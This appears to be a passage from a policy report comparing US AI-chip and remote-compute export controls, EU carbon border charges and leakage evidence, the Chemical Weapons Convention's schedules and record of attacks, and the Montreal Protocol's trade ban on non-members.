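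The two governments extended their trade truce in September, and on 9 November BIS extended its stay of the ownership rule to 10 January 2027. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) stresses that BIS neither withdrew nor revised the rule. Companies may have to start checking ownership in January, but the date depends as much on talks about tariffs and minerals as on whether listed companies are using subsidiaries to buy chips.

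### Limits on rented computing power

The restrictions on purchases left Chinese companies free to rent AI chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of the chips as demand in China fell and nearby data centres began to serve Chinese customers. BIS responded with an interim rule, released on 16 November 2026 and effective 19 November. The rule also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, but kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule for AI chips.

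The new control applies to data centres anywhere in the world that give companies headquartered in China, another D:5 country or Macau access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, so the limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites the same figure from TechCrunch. Sites that share work over a network count together, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading one large system over several buildings.

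A customer cannot train a leading model on 750 H100s, but can train smaller models or run finished ones. The threshold therefore lets ordinary customers rent some computing power but stops any one data centre from supplying enough for the largest projects.

Exporters need a licence to ship chips if they know the chips are going to a data centre that serves Chinese customers above the threshold. A data centre that already has the chips needs permission if it later starts to serve such customers on that scale. Exporters must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers and who owns them. If the operator will not provide this information, BIS assumes that the exporter knew about the forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule also applies when a customer from another country rents the chips and trains a model for a Chinese company.

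Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies. This limits the value of rushing to sign contracts. Days before the rule, Reuters reported that Chinese AI companies were trying to secure capacity abroad, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt if operators report them to BIS, but systems that generate new content are not.

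A separate part of the rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. BIS decides each application partly by how well the country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with American officials. It can add other countries. Holland & Knight reports a further licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

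Buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent don't need these five-country licences as long as the exporter reports the shipments every month. HeadTopics' *US tightens AI chip export rules* notes that the exemption covers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft. A Malaysian cloud company needs a licence for chips that an American competitor nearby can import without one. BIS can supervise American companies more easily, which is a reasonable argument for the exemption. But the exemption also gives them a commercial advantage, and governments in the region may suspect that this was part of its purpose. Exempt companies still face the separate limit on serving Chinese customers.

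Under the rule, Commerce will also monitor countries that tolerate evasion and may restrict imports from them, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. Foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion could go on the Entity List or temporarily lose access to American goods. Import restrictions would be a change from earlier chip rules, which put pressure mainly on companies. They could hurt exporters that have never handled an AI chip, giving them a reason to demand better enforcement from their own government. Washington has not yet imposed such restrictions, so their effect is unknown.

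### What limits American reach

The November rule may exceed BIS's legal powers. Export law covers goods, software and technology, but a data centre that rents out computing power sends none of these to its customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that such services were outside its rules. BIS had also supported a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers.

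BIS avoids part of the problem by regulating the chips and their use after export. It goes further by claiming that its 2023 rule already covered chips in a data centre where a Chinese remote user used more than half of the computing power. Companies that believed renting was legal now have to decide whether to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments significant but contestable.

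The rule also gives more work to BIS, whose enforcement budget, by CNAS's estimate, was already smaller than the profits from a few smuggling cases. The agency must now review applications for five more countries, read monthly reports and judge whether data centre operators around the world are telling the truth about their customers. It has passed much of the checking to exporters, but they depend on information from operators, who earn money from those customers. Chips in a rack look the same whoever is using them, so inspectors may have to check contracts and computer logs as well as serial numbers.

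Cooperation from the host country would make inspections much easier. Wong offered to help American officials check how companies in Singapore use their chips, and Malaysia's trade minister told data centres to comply with the new rule. Both countries want to keep their access to American chips, and Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021. These responses are some evidence that a unilateral rule can produce cooperation, at least in its first days and from governments with a lot to lose.

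The rules also affect countries that Washington relies on. The November rule requires factories to get a licence before handing over certain advanced chips made for designers that BIS has not approved or authorised. This is meant to keep Chinese designers from using foreign factories, but Holland & Knight expects it to immediately disrupt Israeli designers who do not yet have approval. Allies protested successfully against the Diffusion Rule. The narrower country list of 2026 gives fewer governments a reason to object, but leaves more countries that diverted chips could pass through.

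In the long run, the foreign direct product rule works only while manufacturers need American technology, and each extension gives them another reason to look for alternatives. They may not switch quickly, because a factory cannot easily replace machines and software that its engineers have used for years. China has the strongest reason to try, and BIS's December 2024 rule cites the country's ambition to build an "independent and controllable" chip industry. If Chinese factories succeed without American tools, the rule will not cover their output, including anything they sell to third countries. Nvidia made a similar argument when it lobbied against the November rule, warning that limits on remote use would hurt the United States, though it also had sales to protect.

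This method would be much less effective for many other inputs. A chemical supplier in Surat does not need American software to make a fentanyl precursor, and a DNA provider with no American customers may be able to buy its equipment and materials elsewhere. The United States can still sanction or prosecute such companies, but it cannot stop their production by withholding a tool that nobody else sells.

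Beijing can also harm American industry in response to the controls. American manufacturers need rare earths, and the threat of a shortage got the Affiliates Rule suspended twice. BIS issued the November rule as President Trump was travelling to Asia to meet Xi Jinping, China's president. The rule took effect at once, but it is an interim rule, which BIS can easily revise. The next truce deadline falls five weeks before existing data centres need their licences.

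## Carbon leakage and charges at the border

The United States can extend its chip rules to foreign factories because they need American machines. The European Union sells nothing that steelmakers in India or Turkey need as much, but many of them want European customers. The EU uses this to charge for the carbon emitted in making the steel they sell there. A carbon price is less strict than the controls on chips or chemicals, because a company that pays may keep emitting, but its effects abroad are much easier to measure.

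### Goods made elsewhere and cheaper fuel

A carbon price raises a German steelmaker's costs, so some of its customers switch to steel from a country without a carbon price. The company may also build its next furnace there. Either way, emissions move abroad while Germans go on using steel.

Emissions can also rise abroad through the fuel market. If European power stations burn less coal, the world price of coal falls and a power station in Asia may burn more. This can happen without any European company losing a customer or any goods crossing the EU's border. The leakage formula also applies to this case, where participating states cut their purchases, if the roles of buyers and sellers are swapped.

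*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews a modelling study of regional carbon prices in the United States, under which gas replaced some coal in power generation. The study put leakage at 42 per cent. But American coal exports and world gas production also grew, and according to the study this could push leakage above 100 per cent, which would mean that global emissions had risen.

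Leakage can also be negative. If a carbon price leads companies to develop cleaner methods and companies elsewhere copy them, emissions outside the regime fall too.

### What the models predict

Branger and Quirion (2013), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, collected 310 estimates of leakage from 25 modelling studies. Leakage was typically between 5 and 25 per cent (mean 14) without a charge on imports, and between −5 and 15 per cent (mean 6) with one. Whenever a study ran the same scenario with and without a border charge, the charge reduced leakage. After allowing for other differences between the studies, the reduction was 6 percentage points.

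In most models of the whole economy, some leakage remains even with a border charge, probably because the charge does not stop fuel from getting cheaper. Models of a single industry usually leave out the fuel market, and some of them show no leakage once there is a charge.

Branger and Quirion also used the pattern across the studies to predict leakage for three groups of countries, each cutting its emissions by 20 per cent. The basic charge in the table covers imports in all industries. The strict charge does too, but it is based on the foreign producers' actual emissions and includes a refund for exporters.

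| Countries with a carbon price | No border charge | Basic charge | Strict charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 17% | 7% | 0% |
| Industrialised countries except Russia | 12% | 6% | −4% |
| Industrialised countries except Russia, plus China | 10% | 0% | −7% |

Europe produced 15 per cent of world emissions in 2004, and the largest group produced 71 per cent. Estimates of leakage without a border charge are uncertain, ranging from 7 to 27 per cent for Europe alone and from −3 to 22 per cent for the largest group.

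Chen and colleagues found higher leakage in 25 modelling studies of emissions trading, averaging 27 per cent and ranging from −8 to 90. Many of these studies cover only energy or a few carbon-intensive industries, where production or fuel use shifts easily. One model of California's scheme estimated leakage at 45 per cent, mostly because the state can buy electricity from its neighbours.

The two reviews agree that leakage falls as more countries take part, but not on how fast. Chen and colleagues estimate that it falls by 4.7 percentage points for every additional 10 per cent of world emissions covered, while Branger and Quirion put the fall at just over one point. The effect also depends heavily on which countries join. In a 2015 modelling study that Chen and colleagues cite, leakage through traded goods fell from 28 to 3 per cent when China joined the EU's effort. Fuel exporters are important,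 according to another study, because their membership limits leakage through the fuel market.

Clausing and colleagues made a similar comparison for steel and aluminium, with a carbon price of $100 per tonne of CO2. If only the EU and the UK adopt it, their emissions fall by 93 million tonnes and emissions elsewhere rise by 14 million, a leakage rate of about 15 per cent. A border charge lowers the rate to about 9 per cent. The model covers metal markets but not fuel markets, so total leakage would probably be higher.

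If China joins, the coalition's share of world steel consumption rises from 10 to 60 per cent, and its share of aluminium from 9 to 70 per cent. Its members' emissions fall by nearly a billion tonnes, more than ten times as much as with the EU and the UK alone. But without a border charge, world metal prices rise by up to 9 per cent, compared with less than 1 per cent when China stays out. The remaining outsiders therefore expand more, and their emissions rise by more tonnes.

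### What happened after carbon prices came in

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission targets for 37 industrialised countries but none for China or India. Aichele and Felbermayr (2011), in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, tested whether this moved emissions abroad. They calculated the CO2 emitted in producing the goods that 40 countries traded between 1995 and 2007, including emissions from making the materials and electricity used. Countries with targets imported about 8 per cent more CO2 in goods from countries without targets than they otherwise would have. These imports were also about 3 per cent more carbon-intensive. The evidence was robust in at least five of twelve industries, including metals and paper, while textiles and wood products seemed unaffected.

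This 8 per cent measures growth in imported carbon, not the share of a cut that moved abroad, so it is not a leakage rate. Suppose a country's imports contained 100 million tonnes of CO2 and its target led it to cut 50 million tonnes at home. An 8 per cent rise in imported carbon would be 8 million tonnes, or leakage of 16 per cent. If the home cut were only 10 million tonnes, leakage would be 80 per cent. The study also covers only traded goods, so it misses any effect of cheaper fuel.

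Schroeder and Stracca, in *Carbon leakage and international cooperation*, compared emissions inside a country's borders with emissions from everything its people consume, including imports. Carbon taxes began to reduce emissions inside the borders about three years after they were introduced. Consumption emissions fell less, and in countries very open to trade the fall was not statistically significant. This points to leakage, though consumption emissions in those countries may still have fallen by an amount too small to detect. Schroeder and Stracca didn't directly measure changes in other countries' emissions.

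An OECD working paper, *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, gives actual leakage rates for manufacturing in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020. The median was about 3 per cent, but a minority of industries with high rates raised the average to 14 per cent. Rates were much higher in small open economies and in industries such as basic metals.

Chen and colleagues also reviewed after-the-fact studies and found less leakage in them than in the models. When they pooled three studies of international trade, they found no significant effect of emissions trading. Most research on trade covers the first three phases of the EU's system, when the EU gave vulnerable industries large numbers of free allowances. Companies in these industries hardly paid for their emissions, so the system gave their foreign competitors little advantage. The results are a poor guide to what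 will happen as the EU withdraws the free allowances.

Four studies together show a clear shift of new investment towards places without emissions trading. China's regional pilot schemes produced this effect within about three years, even though their average carbon price was only about $5 per tonne. Companies may keep an old plant running at home while building the next one elsewhere, so the shift can take years to appear in trade figures.

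### One tonne of steel at the EU border

The EU's border adjustment covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. An importer must buy certificates for the emissions from producing the goods, at the price European companies pay for their allowances. If the foreign producer has paid a carbon price at home, the importer gets credit for it.

According to Clausing and colleagues, making a tonne of steel in a blast furnace emits 2.4 tonnes of CO2 on average. A small part of this comes from electricity, which the EU does not charge for in steel, but the example below ignores this. At an EU carbon price of $100 per tonne of CO2, the full charge would be $240, almost a quarter of the average world steel price in 2023. How the money is divided depends on the carbon price in the country where the steel was made:

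| Home carbon price per tonne of CO2 | Paid to the home government | Due at the EU border | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $240 | $240 |
| $5 | $12 | $228 | $240 |
| $30 | $72 | $168 | $240 |
| $100 | $240 | $0 | $240 |

The exporter pays the same total in every row, which gives its home government a reason to set its own carbon price and collect the revenue itself. A very low price earns only a very small credit against the border charge. This is stricter than the drug conventions, where a country that signs and does little still counts as a full party.

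In April 2025, the EU had not yet decided which carbon prices paid abroad would count toward the credit. If a price charged only on exported steel qualified, a government could tax steel bound for Europe, keep the revenue, and leave the rest of its industry untaxed. The EU would then have encouraged a carbon price that did little to reduce emissions.

Importers have had to report emissions since October 2023, and under the EU's timetable they have owed money on goods imported since 1 January 2026. In this first year the charge is well below the $240 in the example, because European producers still receive some free allowances and the EU raises the charge only as it withdraws them, a process due to finish by 2035. If free allowances covered 90 per cent of a European steelmaker's emissions, an importer would owe roughly $24 per tonne of steel.

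The UK planned its own charge for 2027. In October 2026 BusinessGreen noted reports that the UK and the EU had agreed to link their carbon markets. If both end up with the same carbon price, there will be little price difference for border charges to offset on trade between them.

### Chips, DNA and drug precursors compared with steel

The effect of coalition size applies to other controls too, if governments measure size by share of supply and not by number of member states. China makes about half of the world's steel, so its participation matters more than that of dozens of small producers. About a third of DNA providers are in China, and China and India are the main sources of fentanyl precursors. Under these controls, too, the last countries to stay outside gain extra from doing so.

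The American exemption for Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls on chipmaking machines, is a similar reward for adopting equivalent rules. American rules on synthetic DNA offer governments a weaker reward, because a foreign company that screens its orders can sell to federally funded laboratories, but its government gains little by requiring other companies to screen. A government that polices its precursor exporters gets no comparable reward.

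Even in climate policy, the reward for joining is only moderately strong. In the simulations by Clausing and colleagues, most countries outside the coalition still do better without a carbon price, because their producers would lose more than their governments would collect. The border charge only reduces that advantage. Aluminium is an exception for lower-income countries, which gain from joining the EU and the UK in the coalition. Many of them already have low-emission plants, as in Mozambique, where smelting runs largely on hydropower.

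A border charge affects only goods that enter the participating market. Producers elsewhere can sell their cleanest metal to Europe and the rest to other customers, without changing how they make either. Only about 23 per cent of the world's steel crosses a border. In 2023 China made 860 million tonnes and used 827 million itself, so a European charge can directly affect very little of its production.

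Border charges suit chips even less. A smuggled AI chip goes into a data centre in China and stays there. It may be used to build a military program or a chatbot for Chinese users, and neither is imported into the United States. Washington could put a charge on AI services that Chinese companies sell in the United States, but that would not affect what they do at home.

Illegal fentanyl does come back across the border, but smugglers do not declare it, so customs officers cannot charge for it and can only search for it, as they already do. DNA is the most like steel, because the seller ships a lawful, labeled product. A rule requiring every company that sells DNA to American customers to screen its orders would work much like a border adjustment, and it too would not cover sales within other countries.

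The measured rates of carbon leakage do not apply to chemical controls either, so a mean of 14 per cent from climate models is no evidence that a chemical control would lose only 14 per cent of its effect. A steel plant takes years to build, which limits how fast production can move. Two of the investment studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed found more leakage in industries that need little capital or can easily relocate. Drug laboratories fit this description much better than steelworks, and leakage in the American methamphetamine market was probably close to 100 per cent.

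Steel buyers and drug makers also respond differently. Buyers have no interest in the emissions and will take cleaner steel at an acceptable price. Paying the charge is also a lawful way to comply. A methamphetamine maker wants the drug itself and will usually look for another way to make it when an input is controlled.

With a leakage rate of 14 per cent, 86 of every 100 tonnes of emissions cut still count. Controls on chips for large AI models can also be valuable when they only partly succeed, but the biggest difference from carbon controls is how much a partial success is worth.

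A weapon may need only one successful purchase, and the buyer can try again after a refusal. Suppose 86 per cent of DNA companies would refuse a dangerous order and a buyer picks companies at random. The chance of success is 14 per cent on the first attempt and 53 per cent within five attempts. The buyer's odds are much worse if the first company to refuse calls the police and the others hear about it.

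## The Chemical Weapons Convention and what near-universal membership left open

Only four countries are outside the Chemical Weapons Convention: Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the convention from The Hague, had 193 member states when its annual conference opened on 23 November 2026, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. Since 2013 attackers have nonetheless used sarin, VX, mustard gas, chlorine and several other poisons. Most of the governments blamed for these attacks were members at the time, which suggests that missing members are not the main weakness of such a regime.

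### Three lists of chemicals

The convention bans chemical weapons and controls the chemicals used to make them. According to NTI, any toxic chemical or precursor, listed or not, counts as a chemical weapon unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose and in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. A government that drops industrial chlorine on a town therefore breaks the convention just as it would with a nerve agent. Under China's drug law before 2019, by contrast, a slightly altered form of fentanyl stayed lawful until officials listed it.

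The lists, called schedules, determine what companies must report, what inspectors check and what exporters may sell to non-members. The table uses the criteria in OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference.

| Schedule | What it covers | Examples | Sales to non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
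| 1 | Chemicals developed or used mainly as weapons, with little or no peaceful use | Sarin, VX | Banned since April 1997 |
| 2 | Chemicals that could help make weapons, have some lawful uses and are not made in large commercial quantities | Some ingredients of inks and flame retardants | Banned since April 2000 |
| 3 | Chemicals that could help make weapons but have major lawful uses and are made in large quantities | Phosgene, a First World War gas now used to make plastics | Allowed with an end-use certificate |

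Members may keep Schedule 1 chemicals only in small quantities and only for research, medicine or defence against an attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) at a Glance*. They must also declare plants that make or use the listed chemicals. By August 2025 the OPCW had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries.

For a Schedule 3 sale, the importing state has to certify that the chemical will serve only permitted purposes and will stay in the country, and give the quantity, the use and the names of the final users. A private buyer therefore cannot write its own assurance, as the suspects in the Surat fentanyl case allegedly did, but a government that secretly wants a weapon can certify its own purchase.

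### What staying outside costs

The convention bars members from trading Schedule 1 and 2 chemicals with non-members, so each country that joins leaves the remaining outsiders with one fewer trading partner. The ban therefore hurts the last outsiders, who under most controls would profit from staying out.

The convention took effect in 1997 with 87 parties. An outsider cut off from all 87 could still have traded Schedule 2 chemicals with more than a hundred other countries, but an outsider today has only three possible trading partners for them. An ink maker in Cairo that needs one of these chemicals, for example, cannot buy it from a German, Indian or Chinese company. It has to use a substitute, make the chemical itself or find a seller in Israel, North Korea or South Sudan. An Egyptian company that made the chemical would have almost no foreign customers.

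The trade restrictions on non-members are still a modest burden for many countries. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that nobody makes in large commercial quantities, and members have agreed exceptions, such as for products that contain only a little of the chemical. Non-members can still buy the high-volume chemicals in Schedule 3 if their governments provide certificates. South Sudan, a non-member, has hardly any chemical industry for the restrictions to affect.

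The best evidence that the trade rules influenced a government comes from the United States. American chemical companies lobbied for ratification in 1997, partly because they expected to lose hundreds of millions of dollars a year in sales if the country stayed out. The Senate approved the convention five days before it took effect. The lobbying shows that the industry took the trade penalty seriously, but it does not show that the penalty decided the vote, because senators also had military and diplomatic reasons to approve the convention.

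The later record suggests that the trade rules did less to bring countries in. Syria stayed out for 13 years after the Schedule 2 ban began and joined in September 2013, when the United States was threatening air strikes. Egypt has a sizeable chemical industry and has never joined. OPCW's *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan for the Universality* (2025) describes how officials try to persuade the last four countries to join through embassy contacts, invitations and observer seats, and does not mention trade. Israel, which signed in 1993 but never ratified, sent six observers to the members' 2024 conference. South Sudan sent two, and North Korea did not answer its invitation.

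A proper test would compare how quickly countries with more and less trade in Schedule 2 chemicals joined before and after April 2000. Without one, the trade rules plausibly explain why some industrial countries joined early, but they do not explain the most recent accessions well.

### Members without the laws

A government that joins has to turn the convention into national law, because the treaty does not by itself let a prosecutor charge a chemist or a trader. The OPCW tracks a minimum set of these laws, called the initial measures. They include definitions, penalties, a ban on prohibited activities and rules for reporting imports and exports. They also cover crimes that citizens commit abroad. OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) gives the number of members at each stage:

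| Laws reported | 2013 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All initial measures | 107 | 128 | 130 |
| Some initial measures | 35 | 36 | 36 |
| None | 47 | 29 | 27 |

About two members a year have completed the set since 2013. At that rate the remaining 63 would need more than 30 years.

These figures come from the governments themselves. Only nine of the 27 members with no reported laws answered the OPCW's 2025 questionnaire, and when a government did not reply, officials generally carried over its earlier status. Some of the 27 may therefore have laws they have not reported. Twenty-five say they have drafted legislation, though some drafts have been stalled for years.

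Gaps in national law also weaken the trade ban. According to OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), 140 members fully prohibit their people and companies from breaking the rules on scheduled chemicals, including the rules on sales to non-members. Another 11 do so in part, and 42 have no reported prohibition. If a trader in one of those 42 countries resold a Schedule 2 chemical to North Korea, the government would be breaching the convention, but the trader might have committed no crime at home.

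Some of the same countries are missing from the controls on drug precursors. Guinea-Bissau, which could not stop cocaine shipments, has no reported chemical weapons laws. The same is true of Chad, which had not asked for advance notice of precursor exports, and Equatorial Guinea, which never joined the drug convention. A government short of lawyers, inspectors and customs officers will probably struggle to enforce any regime it joins. Such governments rely on the same few officials to carry out UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges all states to act against the spread of chemical weapons.

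Complete laws cover a much larger share of chemical production than of member states. China and India, which have two of the world's largest chemical industries, report having them. Most members without laws make few chemicals and matter mainly as possible transit points. The OPCW's count also doesn't measure enforcement, so an unenforced law counts as much as one used to send people to prison.

### Syria before and after it joined

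On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus. *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026), a report in the London-based Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, puts the dead at more than 1,400, though other counts are lower. Syria had not yet joined the convention, so the attack is a clear case of a non-member using chemical weapons.

Syria became a party to the convention on 14 October 2013. International teams removed and destroyed more than 1,300 tons of chemicals that its government had declared. In January 2016 the OPCW confirmed that everything on the declaration had been destroyed, but it could never confirm that the declaration was complete.

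The attacks continued. L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) reports that UN and OPCW investigators repeatedly concluded that government forces had used sarin and chlorine barrel bombs in attacks that killed or injured thousands. Sarin is on Schedule 1 and has no ordinary commercial source, so Syria must have either hidden some or kept making it.

The convention's response was slow. OPCW investigators took until 2020 to publish a finding that blamed the Syrian air force for the March 2017 attacks on the town of Ltamenah. The OPCW's executive council then gave Syria 90 days to declare everything connected with the attacks and correct its original declaration, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group. Syria did not comply. In April 2021 the convention's members took away its right to vote and hold office, and Hiru News' *Chemical weapons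 watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* reports that no member had faced such a sanction before.

When Syria became a member in October 2013, the convention also stopped barring exporters in other member states from selling it Schedule 2 chemicals, although many governments had sanctions of their own. The 2021 decision did not restore the ban. In November 2023 the members recommended for the first time that governments block transfers of certain precursors and equipment to Syria.

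The extent of the cheating became clearer after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. By January 2026 the OPCW had information on more than 100 sites that might have been involved in the programme, besides the 26 that Syria had declared, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. In May inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets with the new government's help. Syria got its OPCW vote back in July, and in August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs.

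Syria offers a rough before-and-after comparison, because the same government was responsible for chemical attacks both as a non-member and as a member of the convention. Assad gave up most of his stockpile when Syria joined, and no later attack killed as many people as the one on Ghouta, though fear of American strikes could also account for the smaller scale.

### Poisonings attributed to Russia

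Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile of about 40,000 tons in September 2017. The following March, according to the British government, Russian operatives used a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union, against a former spy in Salisbury, England. Dawn Sturgess, a local woman with no connection to him, later died of exposure to the poison.

The UK government's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, delivered in November 2026, also blames Russia for two attacks on the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. He survived a Novichok-type agent in 2020. Britain considers it highly likely that epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog, killed him in prison in 2024. Russia denies responsibility for the poisonings. The OPCW confirmed the type of poison used in 2018 and 2020 but did not say who used it.

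In 2018 the Novichoks were not on any of the convention's schedules. Members added two families of them and one individual agent to Schedule 1, effective from June 2020. Two months later Navalny was poisoned with a substance that, according to the OPCW, resembled the newly listed agents but was not itself listed. Epibatidine is not on the schedules either. As far as the OPCW knew, only 82 of the 193 members had the 2020 additions in force in national law by July 2025.

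A longer list would probably not have prevented these attacks. Governments must declare listed chemicals, but a government planning a murder will not do so. A poisoning also takes so little of the agent that a state laboratory can make it without buying anything unusual. The lists are more useful against a private chemist who needs a commercial supplier.

Britain also accuses Russia of using riot control agents, such as tear gas, against Ukrainian soldiers. Police may use these chemicals, but the convention forbids them as a method of warfare. Ukraine had reported more than 10,000 breaches since 2022, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. Ukraine blamed Russia in a national investigation published in November 2026. The OPCW's staff confirmed that the investigation's methods met their standards, but the OPCW has not itself named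 a perpetrator.

### An airport in Malaysia and an armed group in Syria

On 13 February 2017, two women smeared VX on the face of Kim Jong Nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur's international airport. He died soon afterwards. Both women said they thought they were taking part in a television prank. Malaysian police sought several North Koreans who had left the country, and the United States concluded in 2018 that North Korea was responsible. North Korea denies it.

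An outsider carried out this attack, although it took place in a member state. The ban on Schedule 1 trade had been in force for nearly 20 years and made no visible difference, presumably because North Korea can make its own VX. North Korea may also have been a supplier. In 2018 a UN panel that monitors sanctions on the country reported that it had shipped Syria acid-resistant tiles and other equipment suitable for a chemical plant. That is the clearest sign of an outsider helping a member to cheat, but the schedules cover only chemicals, not equipment.

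Islamic State, an armed group that held much of Syria and Iraq, had no government that could join the convention. UN and OPCW investigators found that it had used mustard gas on the Syrian town of Marea in August 2015 and at Umm Hawsh in September 2016. It also made and used the gas in Iraq. Syria and Iraq were both members of the convention, but their commitments had no practical effect in territory that Islamic State controlled because neither country could send inspectors there.

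### Chlorine, and how many cases a missing member explains

The convention deliberately leaves chlorine off its schedules, because industry makes tens of millions of tons of it a year and cities need it to disinfect water. Syria could therefore destroy everything it had declared and still buy chlorine lawfully. Adding chlorine to a schedule would overwhelm the OPCW, whose revised budget for 2027 provides for 241 industry inspections worldwide.

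The table sorts the attacks by the position of whoever is said to have carried them out.

| Attack | Chemical | On a schedule at the time? | Alleged attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghouta, 2013 | Sarin | Yes | Outsider (Syria) |
| Syria after joining | Sarin | Yes | Cheating member |
| Syria after joining | Chlorine | No | Cheating member |
| Marea and Umm Hawsh, 2015–2016 | Mustard gas | Yes | Non-state actor |
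| Kuala Lumpur, 2017 | VX | Yes | Outsider (North Korea) |
| Salisbury, 2018 | Novichok | No | Cheating member (Russia) |
| Navalny, 2020 | Novichok-type agent | No | Cheating member (Russia) |
| Navalny, 2024 | Epibatidine | No | Cheating member (Russia) |
| Ukraine, since 2022 | Riot control agents | No | Cheating member (Russia) |

Non-membership explains two of the nine cases. Six involve members accused of violating the convention, and in five of those six the chemical was not on a schedule. These totals depend on how one groups the attacks, and four of the nine cases rest on accusations that Russia rejects. Without the Russian cases, non-members account for two of five. The table also omits Sudan, a member whose government is accused of using chemical weapons, though nobody has independently confirmed this.

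States outside the convention are still overrepresented. They account for two of the nine cases, though fewer than one state in twenty was outside at the time of any of these attacks. A government that wants chemical weapons has a reason not to join, so this doesn't mean that staying outside causes attacks. Syria is the only one of these governments that moved from outside the convention to inside it, and it kept using chemical weapons after joining.

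Any member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice search of any site in that state, and only a three-quarters majority of the executive council can stop it. As of October 2025 no member had ever asked for one, even in Syria or Russia. Governments may fear that the suspected state would clear the site before inspectors arrived, or would demand a search of their own military bases in return. If North Korea joined, other members could demand an inspection there, but they have never done so with the members they already suspect.

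## What brings reluctant governments into a control regime

The Chemical Weapons Convention bars its members from selling certain chemicals to non-members, so staying out becomes harder as more countries join. Most input controls have no such rule, so a country that stays out earns more each time another one joins. This gives governments a reason to hold back, and a similar trade restriction might change their minds.

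### Ten sellers

Suppose ten countries each sell drug makers 10 tonnes of a precursor a year, at a profit of $1 million a tonne. Every tonne sold, wherever it comes from, does $200,000 of harm in each of the ten countries. If all of them stopped selling, each would lose $10 million in profit and avoid $20 million in harm a year.

Suppose the countries join a control one at a time. Each new member cuts world sales by only 5 tonnes, and the countries still outside share the remaining sales equally. Sales end when the tenth country joins.

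| Countries already in | Each outsider's sales | Profit lost by joining | Harm avoided by joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 tonnes | $10 million | $1 million |
| 5 | 15 tonnes | $15 million | $1 million |
| 8 | 30 tonnes | $30 million | $1 million |
| 9 | 55 tonnes | $55 million | $11 million |

Each country does better by staying out, whatever the others do, although all ten would gain if they all joined. Real governments are probably even more tempted to stay out, since the profit goes to a few companies that know exactly what they would lose, while the harm spreads over millions of people.

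### The Montreal Protocol's trade ban

The *Montreal Protocol* (1987) limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, at first mainly CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. Every state has since joined. Article 4 required members to ban imports of the original controlled chemicals from non-members starting on 1 January 1990. The 1987 text also provided for a ban on imports of products containing them. A country that stayed out to sell CFCs would lose its customers in member countries, and one that exported refrigerators could lose sales there too.

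Duncan Brack explains in his study of the treaty's trade rules that the ban had an exception: a non-member that submitted data and met the limits faced no restrictions. The treaty therefore penalised a country for what it did and not merely for failing to sign. Brack adds that the negotiators later disagreed about the ban's purpose. Some thought it was mainly meant to bring countries in, while others thought it was meant to stop the industry from moving abroad, with higher membership as a side effect.

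A trade ban can reverse the choice in the example. Suppose each country earns $5 million a year from lawful trade with each of the others, and members stop trading with outsiders. Once six countries have joined, the next to join would regain $30 million of trade with them but lose $15 million with the three still outside. That net gain of $15 million is just short of the $16.5 million cost of joining. Once seven have joined, the net gain is $25 million and the cost about $20.7 million, so the eighth country joins, and the last two then have reason to follow.

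No country wants to be among the first few members, however, because it would lose trade with most of the world. A minimum-participation clause solves this by delaying the treaty's start until enough countries have ratified it, which would be eight in the example. The Montreal Protocol needed at least 11 ratifications from parties that accounted for two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals in 1986, and it took effect on 1 January 1989.

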